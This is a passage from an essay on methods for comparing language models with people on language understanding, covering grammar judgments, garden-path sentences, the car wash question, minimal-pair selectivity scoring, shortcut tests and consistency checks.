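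The models gave the expected answers less often than people did in both kinds of case. Many of them, including GPT-5, followed strict logic. Others treated every "if" as "only if", such as Llama 3.3, which gave the expected answer in 97% of cases like the lawn but only 17% of cases like the pizza. So a model could lose marks in the first study for inferring more than the text says, and in the second for not doing so. Since 43% of people's answers to questions like the pizza one were "wrong", a wrong answer there is very weak evidence against understanding. The better evidence that people and models differ is that many models applied one rule to both kinds of sentence, whereas people, as a group, treated them differently.

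### Practice before the test

Human and machine scores can also differ because only one side knew what the test was about. In "The keys that the man holds are red", the verb "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that Transformer models were nearly perfect on the inner verb in such short sentences. When the researchers added three words, as in "the man near the cabinets", accuracy on that verb fell below chance. People had done better in an earlier experiment, so the result looked like evidence that models handle nested sentences worse than people do.

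Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, noticed that the people had received instructions and substantial training, while the models had received neither. He gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, much less than the people had been given in training. The models then consistently scored higher than the people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. His reanalysis of the human data suggested that people might have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

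Examples can teach a rule as well as explain a task. The models probably already had most of the ability before they saw Lampinen's examples, because their improvement hardly depended on which words and structures the examples contained. The people's training could also have taught the rule or just explained the task, so their final scores don't show how well they understood nested sentences when they arrived.

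### Judging grammar

Several of the same researchers took part in an earlier exchange about grammar. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested three OpenAI models and 80 people on whether sentences were grammatically correct. The models tended to answer yes whatever the sentence. Their answers also changed when the question was repeated, while people who started with a wrong answer mostly moved to the right one.

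In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues reanalysed the results using *minimal pairs*, pairs of test items that differ in one small respect that should change the answer. They wrote a partner for each of the 80 sentences, so that one of the pair was grammatical and the other wasn't, and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. Two of the original models now did almost perfectly except on nested sentences, where people had scored only 47%. They also gave models the exact question that people had answered. Two older models remained near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

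Some of the official answers may also be wrong. The original study counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the native speakers accepted it. It is odd to treat all of those judgments as mistakes.

In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), the original team of Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected that people had judged single sentences, while Hu and colleagues let models compare two. To make the comparison more equal, they looked for a cut-off probability that would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off classified only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly, about the same accuracy as the models' original answers.

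This is a weak objection, because a sentence's probability depends on much more than its grammar. "The ocelot sneezed" is grammatical, but a model may well find it less probable than a common mistake made of common words. Comparing two nearly identical sentences removes most of the effect of these other factors. But Leivada and colleagues are right that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another, and a model that can't do so lacks an ability people have.

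They also found that Hu and colleagues had marked a strange reply as correct. A model was supposed to reply with C for a correct sentence or N for an incorrect one, but it wrote "I will be meeting with John and Karen C". It had probably continued the text instead of answering the question, and the reply was marked correct because it ended in C. In a longer article, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, the team marked all such replies wrong. With this marking, people beat the two older models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 still beat people. Leivada and colleagues suggest that these two might have benefited from exposure to the test online.

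In the same article, Leivada and colleagues argue that doing well on one task doesn't prove that a model has human-like abilities. They concede that failing one task likewise "does not predict a ubiquitous failure across all possible tasks", and say they had claimed only that the models judged grammar less well than people. This is a sound defence of the grammar study, but it counts against their study of "John deceived Mary", whose final version came out seven months later. In that study, they and two co-authors inferred from one kind of question that the models lacked real understanding of language.

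That study also opened with a table of difficult sentences that GPT-3 and ChatGPT had misjudged, but the table included no human ratings. Goldberg and colleagues asked their 120 participants to rate seven of these sentences from 1 (completely ungrammatical) to 7 (completely grammatical). The average rating contradicted the official answer on six of the seven. People gave 4.9 to "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until one tries to work out what is being compared, and only 1.4 to a nested sentence that grammarians accept.

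In December 2025, Murphy and other critics, including Dentella, Leivada and Marcus, reported similar mistakes by a newer model, o3-mini. Their paper, *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, found that the model accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have". The human ratings of the sentence about Russia make this a poor example of a failure to understand English. In a more telling example, they asked the model for a complex sentence that was unmistakably ungrammatical, and it produced a surreal but grammatical one. They point out that a person could meet this request by listing random words.

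### Garden-path sentences

Readers of "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" tend to think the man hunted the deer, and then have to start again when they reach "ran". Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because it leads readers towards the wrong structure. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) compares people with 31 models on four kinds of garden-path sentence and three other difficult structures. The paper appeared at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July 2026.

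People got 26% of the garden-path questions right, while GPT-5 got 47% right when set to do little reasoning. On sentences with two levels of nesting, such as "The boy that the cat the dog scared liked laughed", people scored 32% and GPT-5 scored 98%. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that nested sentences strain people's memory more than a model's, whereas a garden-path sentence requires the reader to discard a wrong interpretation. Their scores don't test this directly.

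The human scores are so low partly because the conditions were hard. Words appeared one at a time, half a second apart. People then had five seconds to answer, and running out of time counted as a mistake. The models had the whole sentence. Each person answered only one test question, which avoided fatigue but gave them no chance to learn what sort of trick to expect.

Some of the expected answers are also debatable. People were supposed to say no when asked whether the man hunted the deer, and only 13% did. The sentence doesn't say what he hunted, but if a man is hunting and a deer runs into the woods, it is sensible to suspect that he was hunting the deer. The kissing questions have the same problem. Some of the people who said yes may have misread the sentence, while others may have understood it and guessed what had happened.

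If GPT-5 misreads a garden-path sentence, we can't infer that it doesn't understand English, because people who understand English misread the same sentences. GPT-5 scored higher than the people did, but this doesn't show that it understands English better, since the researchers hurried the people and removed the sentence from view.

### Comparing machines with ideal people

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word *anthropofabulation* in 2013 for a double standard in comparisons between people and animals, and later applied it to machines. Such comparisons define a mental ability by what humans do but exaggerate how well they do it. An animal or a machine then has to match a person who never gets tired, distracted or confused. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* mentions several later proposals to borrow methods from research on animals, partly to avoid such assumptions.

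The table of difficult sentences clearly exaggerates how much worse the models did than people, because it compared the models with answers that most people wouldn't have given. The main test in the same study was fairer, since Dentella and colleagues measured how well people performed. A comparison can also exaggerate a model's ability. Someone who compares a model's score with that of people who had five seconds to answer may conclude that the model is superhuman when it only had an easier test.

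People often make mistakes in things they understand. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by hand takes 25 single-digit multiplications, or perhaps 60 small steps with the carrying and adding. Someone who slips on one step in 200 will get about 26% of these problems wrong, and even at one slip in 1,000 steps they will get about 6% wrong. Nobody would use either error rate to argue that the person doesn't understand multiplication.

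Some mistakes are harder to explain as slips in a long procedure. In experiments that Gary Lupyan published in 2013, some adults classified 798 as an odd number. Such mistakes occurred even without time pressure and among people who could state the rule. If a chatbot had called 798 odd, someone would probably have published it as proof that the chatbot had no concept of an even number. (Some people also get the question about the car wash wrong.)

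These examples don't excuse every machine error. The human baseline has to come from the same task, so people's trouble with long multiplication doesn't excuse a model whose output implies that people can eat bricks. But critics who say that nothing with understanding would make a certain mistake should check how often people make it.

### Correcting oneself

The best reply to the charge of anthropofabulation is that people's mistakes differ from a model's because people can correct them. Someone who gets a sum wrong can usually find the mistake by going through it again. Dentella and colleagues argue that people can misjudge a difficult sentence because of distraction and limited memory, but process it correctly "upon reflection". They see no similar explanation for a model's errors.

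Two findings suggest that many human mistakes come from haste or forgetting. In the grammar study, people who began with a wrong answer mostly moved to the right one when the question came up again, while the models kept changing their answers without improving. On the questions about who kissed whom, people's scores rose from 73% to 85% when they could reread.

But reflection doesn't remove all mistakes. With the text in front of them, people still got 15% of those questions wrong. In the original study, 349 of the 400 participants made at least one mistake, although each saw every question three times. The people who called 798 odd weren't in a hurry either. Some might have changed their minds if an experimenter had asked them to divide 798 by two, but the experimenter would have supplied part of the correction.

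Reasoning models have also made self-correction a poor way to tell people and machines apart, because a language model may now correct its first mistake. On the four kinds of garden-path sentence, letting GPT-5 reason more raised its scores by 29 to 55 percentage points, to between 81% and 94%. Dentella and colleagues had no such models to test in 2023, so this result doesn't refute their claims about the models they tested.

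The smallest DeepSeek and Qwen models did worse on average with extra reasoning, losing 11 to 26 points. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar won't discover them by thinking longer, and the same seems true of a weak model. So if an error disappears with more time, that is some evidence that the ability was there, though the extra steps may also let a model reach the answer in a different way.

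A fair comparison would give people and models the same chance to correct their answers. Researchers could show both the same sentences, collect their first answers, and then ask both to check each answer without revealing whether it was right. They would have to ask about right answers too. Otherwise, a system that reversed its answer whenever someone questioned it would look as if it had corrected itself.

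### Which mistakes people would not make

A critic can also argue that the kind of error matters more than the rate. A person and a program may both get 17% of the questions wrong, but if the program's mistakes make no sense to anyone who speaks English, the equal scores are misleading. This is a good argument in principle, since a single bizarre error can outweigh many ordinary ones.

In an example from Dentella and colleagues, a text said that John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, and Gemini was asked whether Franck was read to. It replied that it was impossible to say for sure, in part because it didn't know what John was reading. A person would be unlikely to need that information to answer. GPT-3 made an equally odd mistake when it tried to correct a sentence about a nurse whom a clinic had hired and instead wrote about a nurse who hired a patient.

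However, the study had no human explanations to compare with Gemini's, because all 400 people answered in one word even when they were free to write more. Dentella and colleagues treat this as a further difference between people and models, but it also means that their strongest examples have no human baseline. If people had had to explain their wrong answers, some of their explanations might have been strange too. Most of the models also did better when told to use one word, so some of the odd reasoning may have come from their tendency to write long, cautious replies.

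Several findings suggest that models' mistakes often resemble ours. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, tested OpenAI models on 61 problems, including classic puzzles that lead people into fallacies. The proportion of human-like fallacies rose from 18% with GPT-3 to 34% with GPT-4. Amouyal and colleagues found that larger models tended to rank the seven difficult structures in an order closer to the human one. The correlation with the human order was 0.93 for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, where 1 would mean the same order. That is a close match, but a ranking of only seven structures is weak evidence about individual sentences.

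Studdiford and Lupyan (2025), in *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, asked people and models questions about everyday situations. They found that models sometimes gave a right answer for the wrong reason, and that some apparently catastrophic mistakes came from applying the wrong picture of the situation, often in the way people do. Their one-page summary gives no figures, so it is not clear how common either was. Still, the findings are a reason to examine a strange answer closely before calling it inhuman.

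A human-like mistake is not strong evidence of human-like understanding. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica think models pick up people's fallacies from the text people write. A model that repeats the popular wrong answer to a famous puzzle might only be matching a pattern, because that answer often follows the question in written text. Testing models on new puzzles that provoke the same fallacy in people would help rule out memorising, as new stories would have done in the dispute over GPT-3.

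Researchers should be able to test the claim about non-human errors directly by requiring people and models to explain their answers, collecting the wrong ones, editing them to a similar length and asking judges to guess which came from people. If the judges couldn't tell, "distinctly non-human" would be the wrong description. If they could, the researchers would know which kinds of mistake identified the models, and could count how often people and models made each. None of the studies in this dispute did this.

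## Changing one fact in the question

People's scores help a tester judge how surprising a mistake is, but they don't show why a system gave a particular answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. If the chatbot says "drive", a tester can't tell from this answer alone whether it took the car into account or says "drive" whenever anyone asks whether to walk or drive.

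The tester can tell these chatbots apart by changing one fact. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, they don't need the car, so walking makes more sense. The two questions form a minimal pair, and a chatbot that always says "drive" will get the gift card question wrong.

With the error rates used earlier (5% for a system that understands and 50% for one that guesses), one right answer multiplies the odds that the system understands by 1.9. If mistakes on the two questions are independent, a system that understands gets both right about 90% of the time and one that guesses does so 25% of the time, so getting both right multiplies the odds by 3.6. The pair is even more useful for ruling out a system that always says "drive", because that system always gets the original question right and the changed one wrong.

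### Twin sentences and inference shortcuts

Researchers had used paired questions long before the car wash. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, which he called Winograd schemas. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun, or always picks the subject, gets one sentence of the pair right and the other wrong. The sentence about glow sticks and mason jars that Huginn had to complete comes from a later test of the same type.

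According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), no system beat chance on the original 285 sentences until 2018, when one scored 57.1%, and a year later a version of the language model RoBERTa scored 90.1%. If every sentence has a twin, a score of 90% means that the model got both twins right in at least 80% of the pairs, so its answers must have depended on the word that changed. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan and colleagues, including Levesque's fellow sceptics Davis and Marcus, reviewed the test's history and declared it beaten.

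Few people concluded that RoBERTa had common sense. A pair of sentences that differ in one word can expose a program that ignores that word, but some shortcuts use the changed word. For example, "The knife cut the bread because it was sharp" can be paired with the same sentence ending in "soft". A program that knows nothing about cutting can work out what "it" refers to in both sentences if it has learned that "sharp" often appears near "knife" and "soft" near "bread".

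In 2019 a different test targeted particular shortcuts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied programs that decide whether one sentence guarantees the truth of another. They suspected that the programs were relying on three shortcuts, each of which usually gives the right answer in ordinary text:

- **Shared words:** say yes if all the words of the second sentence are in the first. This fails for "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer".
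- **An unbroken run of words:** say yes if the second sentence appears word for word inside the first. This fails for "The dog near the children slept" and "The children slept".
- **A complete clause:** say yes if the second sentence is a grammatical unit of the first. This fails for "If the train is late, Anna will walk" and "The train is late".

HANS is a large set of examples in which the shortcuts often fail. BERT, one of the best models of the time, did very badly on it. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) explains that a model that follows any of these shortcuts will get all of the HANS examples right where the answer is yes and none where it is no. Someone who saw only its results on the yes examples would think it was perfect.

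The 2023 paper reports that RoBERTa and the much larger GPT-3 performed similarly on HANS after training on the same ordinary examples. The shortcuts work well on those examples, so the training did little to make either model learn anything else. The result is therefore better evidence about what that kind of training teaches than about what a large model can learn.

### Walking to the car wash

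*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the car wash question to a February 2026 post on the social network Mastodon. A user called Kévin had asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive 50 metres to a car wash. All four recommended walking. Critics of AI shared the question widely as proof that chatbots understand nothing.

Opper, a company that gives software developers access to many models, then put the question to 53 of them. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that 42 answered "walk" on the first attempt. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five answered "drive" every time, 15 did sometimes, and 33 never did.

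The five reliable models were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, two Gemini 3 models and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's result is odd because it was a small and outdated model, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times in ten. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite may have been better at reasoning about errands, or it may just have been biased towards answering "drive". We can't tell which from Opper's survey, because it had no question to which the right answer was "walk".

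The models also had to give reasons, which show that one right answer can be poor evidence of understanding. Perplexity's model Sonar answered "drive" at the first attempt because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the next ten attempts it gave the same argument but answered "walk" every time. In the raw answers Opper published, Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended walking partly because it "will allow you to easily transport your car to the wash".

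Opper also commissioned a human baseline from Rapidata, a company that collects people's judgments online. Rapidata gave about 10,000 people the same question and the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". These are Opper's own figures. Wunderlich describes the participants as having had "two buttons and no time to think". It's hard to believe that 28.5% of people don't know that a car has to be at the car wash. If everyone who read the question properly chose "drive" and everyone else pressed a button at random, then 57% of participants pressed at random. Some may also have read the question carefully and imagined a different errand.

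So a single "walk" is weaker evidence against understanding than the critics supposed. A system that recommends walking for every short distance will say "walk" every time, but people, who understand car washes, also said it 28.5% of the time. These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, which would lower the probability that a system understands from 50% to 22%.

GPT-5 answered correctly in seven of ten attempts, and 71.5% of people answered correctly. Wunderlich remarks that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average person, but the human figure is a proportion of people, not of repeated attempts by one person. Most people would presumably give the same answer if asked ten times, whereas GPT-5 kept changing its answer.

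Two IBM researchers thought people were reading too much into the question. In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, Chris Hay said the models that failed were typically small or had their "thinking" switched off. That fits some of Opper's results, such as GPT-5-mini's ten failures, but Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, was right only twice in ten attempts. Marina Danilevsky said the question no longer worked because models had learned it from Reddit. This was too strong, since models still gave different answers in two later comparisons on Opper's website. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 said "drive" and GPT-5.5 said "walk". In the other, GPT-5.5 said "drive" and Claude Opus 4.7 initially said "walk". These were single attempts, so they don't show which model was better.

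### Getting a model to say "drive"

Many of the wrong answers don't seem to come from ignorance about cars. Jo put a 100-metre version of the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and it said "walk" in all 20 attempts. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking, it corrected itself 19 times. (That question gives away a lot, as Jo admits.)

Jo then tried to get the right answer on the first attempt. Telling the model what car the user had, and that it was in the driveway, produced only six right answers in 20. Telling it to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering produced 17. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17, and as getting the person there in the three failures. Stating the goal seems to have been the useful step, and it needed no new information. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue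 and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models often have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it.

The improvement depended on what else was in the prompt. In Jo (2026), *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 100 out of 100 attempts with the same short instructions. When Jo put those instructions inside the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching product, the model was right in 0% to 30% of attempts. The longer prompt also included an instruction to lead with specifics, which seems to have made the model answer before it reasoned. One reply began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained that the car had to be there.

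The right answer in all of these trials, though, was "drive", so instructions that made Claude say "drive" to everything would have scored 100%. What Claude wrote about the task is some evidence that this didn't happen, but a question with the opposite answer would have been a better check.

### Selectivity

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, built their study around this check. They gave models questions in two versions, one in which a hidden requirement applies (the car must be at the car wash) and one in which a changed fact removes it (the person only wants a gift card). Let pA be the rate at which a model says "drive" when the car must be there, and pR the rate at which it says "drive" when the car need not be there. The model's *selectivity* is the difference:

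S = pA − pR

A model that always answers both versions correctly has pA = 1 and pR = 0, so S = 1. A model that always answers "drive" scores 100% on the original question, but it has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so S = 0. S is also 0 for a model that always answers "walk" and for one that picks between the two at random, because changing the fact doesn't affect how often they answer "drive".

Most tests of this kind have used only questions where the requirement applies, so the score they report is pA. To see how misleading this can be, compare pA with the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions. Its accuracy is pA when the car must be there and 1 − pR when it need not be, so

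paired accuracy = (pA + 1 − pR) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

Subtracting this from the ordinary score gives

pA − (pA + 1 − pR) / 2 = (pA + pR − 1) / 2 = (pR − (1 − pA)) / 2

Here pR is how often the model applies the requirement when it shouldn't, and 1 − pA is how often it misses the requirement when it should apply it. The ordinary score therefore overstates the paired one by half the difference between these two error rates. A model that always says "drive" has error rates of 1 and 0, so the overstatement is 50 percentage points, with a score of 100% on the ordinary test and 50% on the paired one. If a model always says "walk", the ordinary score understates the paired one by the same amount. If a model makes both errors equally often, the two scores are equal.

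### Moving the car wash further away

Li and colleagues also measured how much the distance and the need for the car each affected the answer. They used seven models with public weights: five of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared the probabilities each model gave to "walk" and "drive", without having it write anything. They tested 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for a trip to the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

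A model that treats the need for the car as decisive should favour driving to the car wash at every distance, but six of the seven models favoured walking at 100 metres however Li and colleagues worded the question. They began to favour driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their preference for walking also faded with distance in much the same way for the car wash as for the coffee shop. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that the curves differed only in height and scale.

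The need for the car did affect the probabilities. Qwen3.5-27B gave walking about 450 times the probability of driving for coffee 10 metres away, but only 11 times for a car wash at the same distance. The change of purpose cut the odds of walking by a factor of about 40, but the answer was "walk" both times. A person who saw only the answers might conclude that the model had ignored the car. So when S is 0, the fact didn't change the model's choice, but it may still have affected the probabilities behind it.

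Unlike the other models, GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but it was also much less likely to recommend walking in general. For coffee 10 metres away, it gave walking only about 2.5 times the probability of driving, so a small shift towards driving was enough to change the answer. Its preference for driving grew as the car wash got further away, so Li and colleagues conclude that it made the decision in the same way as the models that got the answer wrong.

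This standard may be too strict. Someone who is sure they need the car could reasonably be even surer if the car wash is 5 kilometres away, so a preference that grows with distance isn't necessarily a sign of poor reasoning. Two other results are better grounds for doubting GPT-OSS-120B. It slightly favoured walking to a tyre shop 10 metres away to replace a flat tyre, although Li and colleagues count driving as the right answer there too. In Opper's survey, where it had to give a reason with its answer, it answered "drive" to the car wash question in only one of ten attempts.

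### One hundred pairs

Three errands are too few to support a general claim, so Li and colleagues first wrote a set of 500 prompts and tested 14 models on them. When they checked 100 pairs from this set, only four were close enough to count as minimal pairs. The two versions differed in length by about ten words on average, and a model could have been responding to any of the differences. They then wrote a stricter test called CORE-100, with 100 everyday scenarios. In one, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough for a person to carry, which reverses the choice that people prefer. The two versions of a scenario never differ in length by more than two words.

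To choose the scenarios, Li and colleagues had five people judge each version of 141 candidates. One condition for keeping a scenario was that at least four of the five agreed on the better action. They then gave ten models both versions of each scenario, seven times each. In the table, pA and pR are the rates at which models chose the action the hidden requirement calls for, which is not always driving.

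| | pA | pR | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

All ten models applied an absent requirement more often than they missed a real one, so the ordinary score overstated how well they did. GPT-5.4 missed the requirement 8.4% of the time and wrongly applied it 30.6% of the time. Its ordinary score of 91.6% is 11.1 points higher than its paired score of 80.5%, which is half the difference between those two error rates. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, so it came first on the ordinary score, but it came fourth on the paired one. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it made the same choice whether or not the requirement applied.

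The human figure is too high to be a fair baseline, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the same judgments were also used to select the scenarios. At least four of five people had to agree on each version, so their pA had to be at least 0.8 and their pR at most 0.2. This guaranteed people a selectivity of at least 0.6, almost exactly what GPT-5.4 achieved. A new group of people would probably score below 0.867. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over people is also too small to be meaningful, since the margin of error on its score, 0.82 to 0.92, includes the human figure.

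One kind of mistake is also more serious than the other. Someone who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed, but someone who drives there to buy a gift card still gets it. In the second case, the model's answer differs from what most people consider sensible, perhaps because training made its answers cautious, and about one in ten human judgments matched it. The difference in seriousness matters if S measures how good a model's advice is. It matters less if the question is whether a right answer depended on the hidden requirement, because an answer the model would have given without the requirement is little evidence that it did.

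The original failure persisted. Sixteen of the scenarios required an object to be at the destination, as the car wash does. When that requirement applied, the ten models together chose correctly on 73% of attempts, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of requirement. GPT-5.4 chose correctly on 47%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. These model versions date from July 2026, and nobody seems to have published CORE-100 scores for the leading models released since.

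Testing with pairs also changed the conclusions about attempts to improve the models. Li and colleagues tried three general instructions, such as to list the conditions that the goal requires, on each of four models. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a reliable gain in selectivity, and it was small. A further instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, hardly changed DeepSeek R1's ordinary score, but it made the model wrongly apply requirements much more often and cut its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. None of these was Jo's four-step instruction, so that instruction might still make a model more selective as well as more likely to say "drive".

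The marking can go wrong in the same way. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark some of the answers, with a note saying which requirement the scenario tested. In the versions where the requirement had been removed, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong, but it made no mistakes without the note.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Testers can also change a familiar set of facts to see whether a model has learned a general method. In one puzzle, for example, "abc" becomes "abd" and the model has to work out what "ijk" becomes. The answer is "ijl", because the last letter moves forward by one. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or outperformed people on a range of new analogy problems, including puzzles of this type.

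As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test in 2024 with the alphabet in a different order. If the new alphabet begins x, k, w, f, m, then "xkw" becomes "xkf", and "kwf" should become "kwm". The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. A model that had merely seen many puzzles in the normal alphabet would do well on those and badly on the new ones.

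Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, something language models did badly unless they could run a program. Counting would then be an auxiliary factor. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible, noting that people also need to keep track of positions but can look back at the alphabet on the page.

The reply is partly persuasive because shuffling the alphabet changes the order of many letters at once and makes the model work from a list it has never used. The original and shuffled puzzles are therefore not a minimal pair, and a drop in the score has several possible causes. A tester can separate them by asking the model which letter comes after "w" in the new alphabet. If it usually gets this wrong, its failure on the puzzles shows little about its ability to reason by analogy. If it gets this right and still can't solve "kwf",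 something other than finding the next letter caused the failure. As with the Tower of Hanoi, solving the puzzles with a program would not show that the model can carry out the procedure unaided.

### Reworded arithmetic

GSM-Symbolic, a test that Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns school arithmetic problems into templates whose names and numbers can vary. For example, if Tom picks 12 apples on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday, he has 36. If Tom becomes Anna, the answer is still 36, and if 12 becomes 13, it is 39. Some versions add an irrelevant remark, such as that four of the apples were green. The models' scores fell when the numbers changed and fell further when a remark was added. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning from their training data and couldn't reason logically.

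A model may score differently on the new versions because it memorised the original problems, which had been public for years. The new numbers may also make the sums harder, and a model can get a harder sum wrong even when it has understood the problem. Scores vary by chance too. If a model is right 95% of the time, its score will typically vary by about two points from one set of 100 problems to another, so a small drop in one model's score means little. Mistakes caused by the irrelevant remarks are better evidence about understanding, because the arithmetic stays the same. A model that subtracts the four green apples has misread the situation. But pupils learn to expect that every number in a word problem matters, and some of them might subtract the green apples too. A fair comparison between models and pupils would need the pupils' scores on the same problems.

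Later tests have extended the method beyond arithmetic. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions come in 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as one original and three versions with different wording, objects or layout. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently across the versions, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

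These figures show that current models still make mistakes on easy questions, but they are weak evidence that the new wording caused those mistakes. A model that randomly gets 3% of questions wrong will get four in a row right only 89% of the time, even if wording makes no difference. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once, so the exam is a poor measure of how often models fail ordinary questions. And 73% of the wrong answers came from problems with seeing what was in a picture rather than with understanding language.

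### What a passed pair leaves open

A model that says "drive" to get the car washed and "walk" to buy a gift card has answered both questions correctly. It might have worked out where the car needs to be, or it might have learned to associate gift cards with small errands and small errands with walking. This pair has the same weakness as the sentences about the knife and the bread, because the changed words may themselves suggest the right answer.

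More questions can rule out this shortcut. The tester could ask whether to walk or drive to the car wash "to use the gift card I got for a car wash". The question still contains "gift card", but now the user needs to bring the car. The tester could also ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash where the user left the car this morning. The car still needs washing, but it is already there, so the user should walk. A model that relied on "gift card" or on "wash my car" would get at least one of these questions wrong. If a model correctly answers dozens of such questions that the tester wrote in advance and kept off the web, any shortcut that explains its success has to be nearly as complicated as the facts about cars and errands.

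Memorising is a smaller problem for pairs than for single questions. A model that has learned the answer to the car wash question from Reddit may say "drive" in the gift-card version as well, and its selectivity will then be low. As Li and colleagues say, paired scoring partly discounts what a model has learned from the original. But they have published examples of their pairs, including the gift-card pair, and a later model could learn both answers.

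Even unpublished pairs can't show how a model reached its answers, because a table like LOOK-UP's could pass them if it had enough entries. Li and colleagues therefore limit their claims to what models do. They suggest looking inside models as they answer minimal pairs, to check whether the one changed word alters an internal representation of where the car has to be, or only the strength of a general preference for driving.

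## Comparing a system's answers with one another

A tester can spot a contradiction between a system's answers without knowing which one is right, whereas marking a pair of questions about a car wash requires knowing the right answer to both. If a chatbot says that a poem is a haiku and later says that it isn't, even someone who has never heard of haiku can tell that at least one of the answers is wrong. The wavering answers that Dentella and colleagues recorded were contradictions of this kind.

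We can also compare a system's answers across tasks. Someone who understands what a haiku is can define it as a three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables, write one, notice when someone else's has an extra syllable, and judge it the same way next week. If a system can do only some of these, we have reason to doubt that it fully grasps the concept.

A tester can find a contradiction without comparing the system with people, but the comparison matters when judging how much the contradiction counts. Suppose a system gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p each time, independently. Two of its answers will then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 9.5% for a system that is right 95% of the time and 50% for one that guesses. A contradiction therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 5 against understanding, compared with 10 for an answer the tester knows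 to be wrong. If people who understand the subject contradict themselves more than 9.5% of the time, the ratio is lower.

### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory and a set of tests based on this idea. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

Their theory starts from the fact that exams work for people, even though an exam contains a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask. Exams work because people misunderstand things in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make that mistake both when defining a haiku and whenever they write one, so one or two questions are enough to reveal it.

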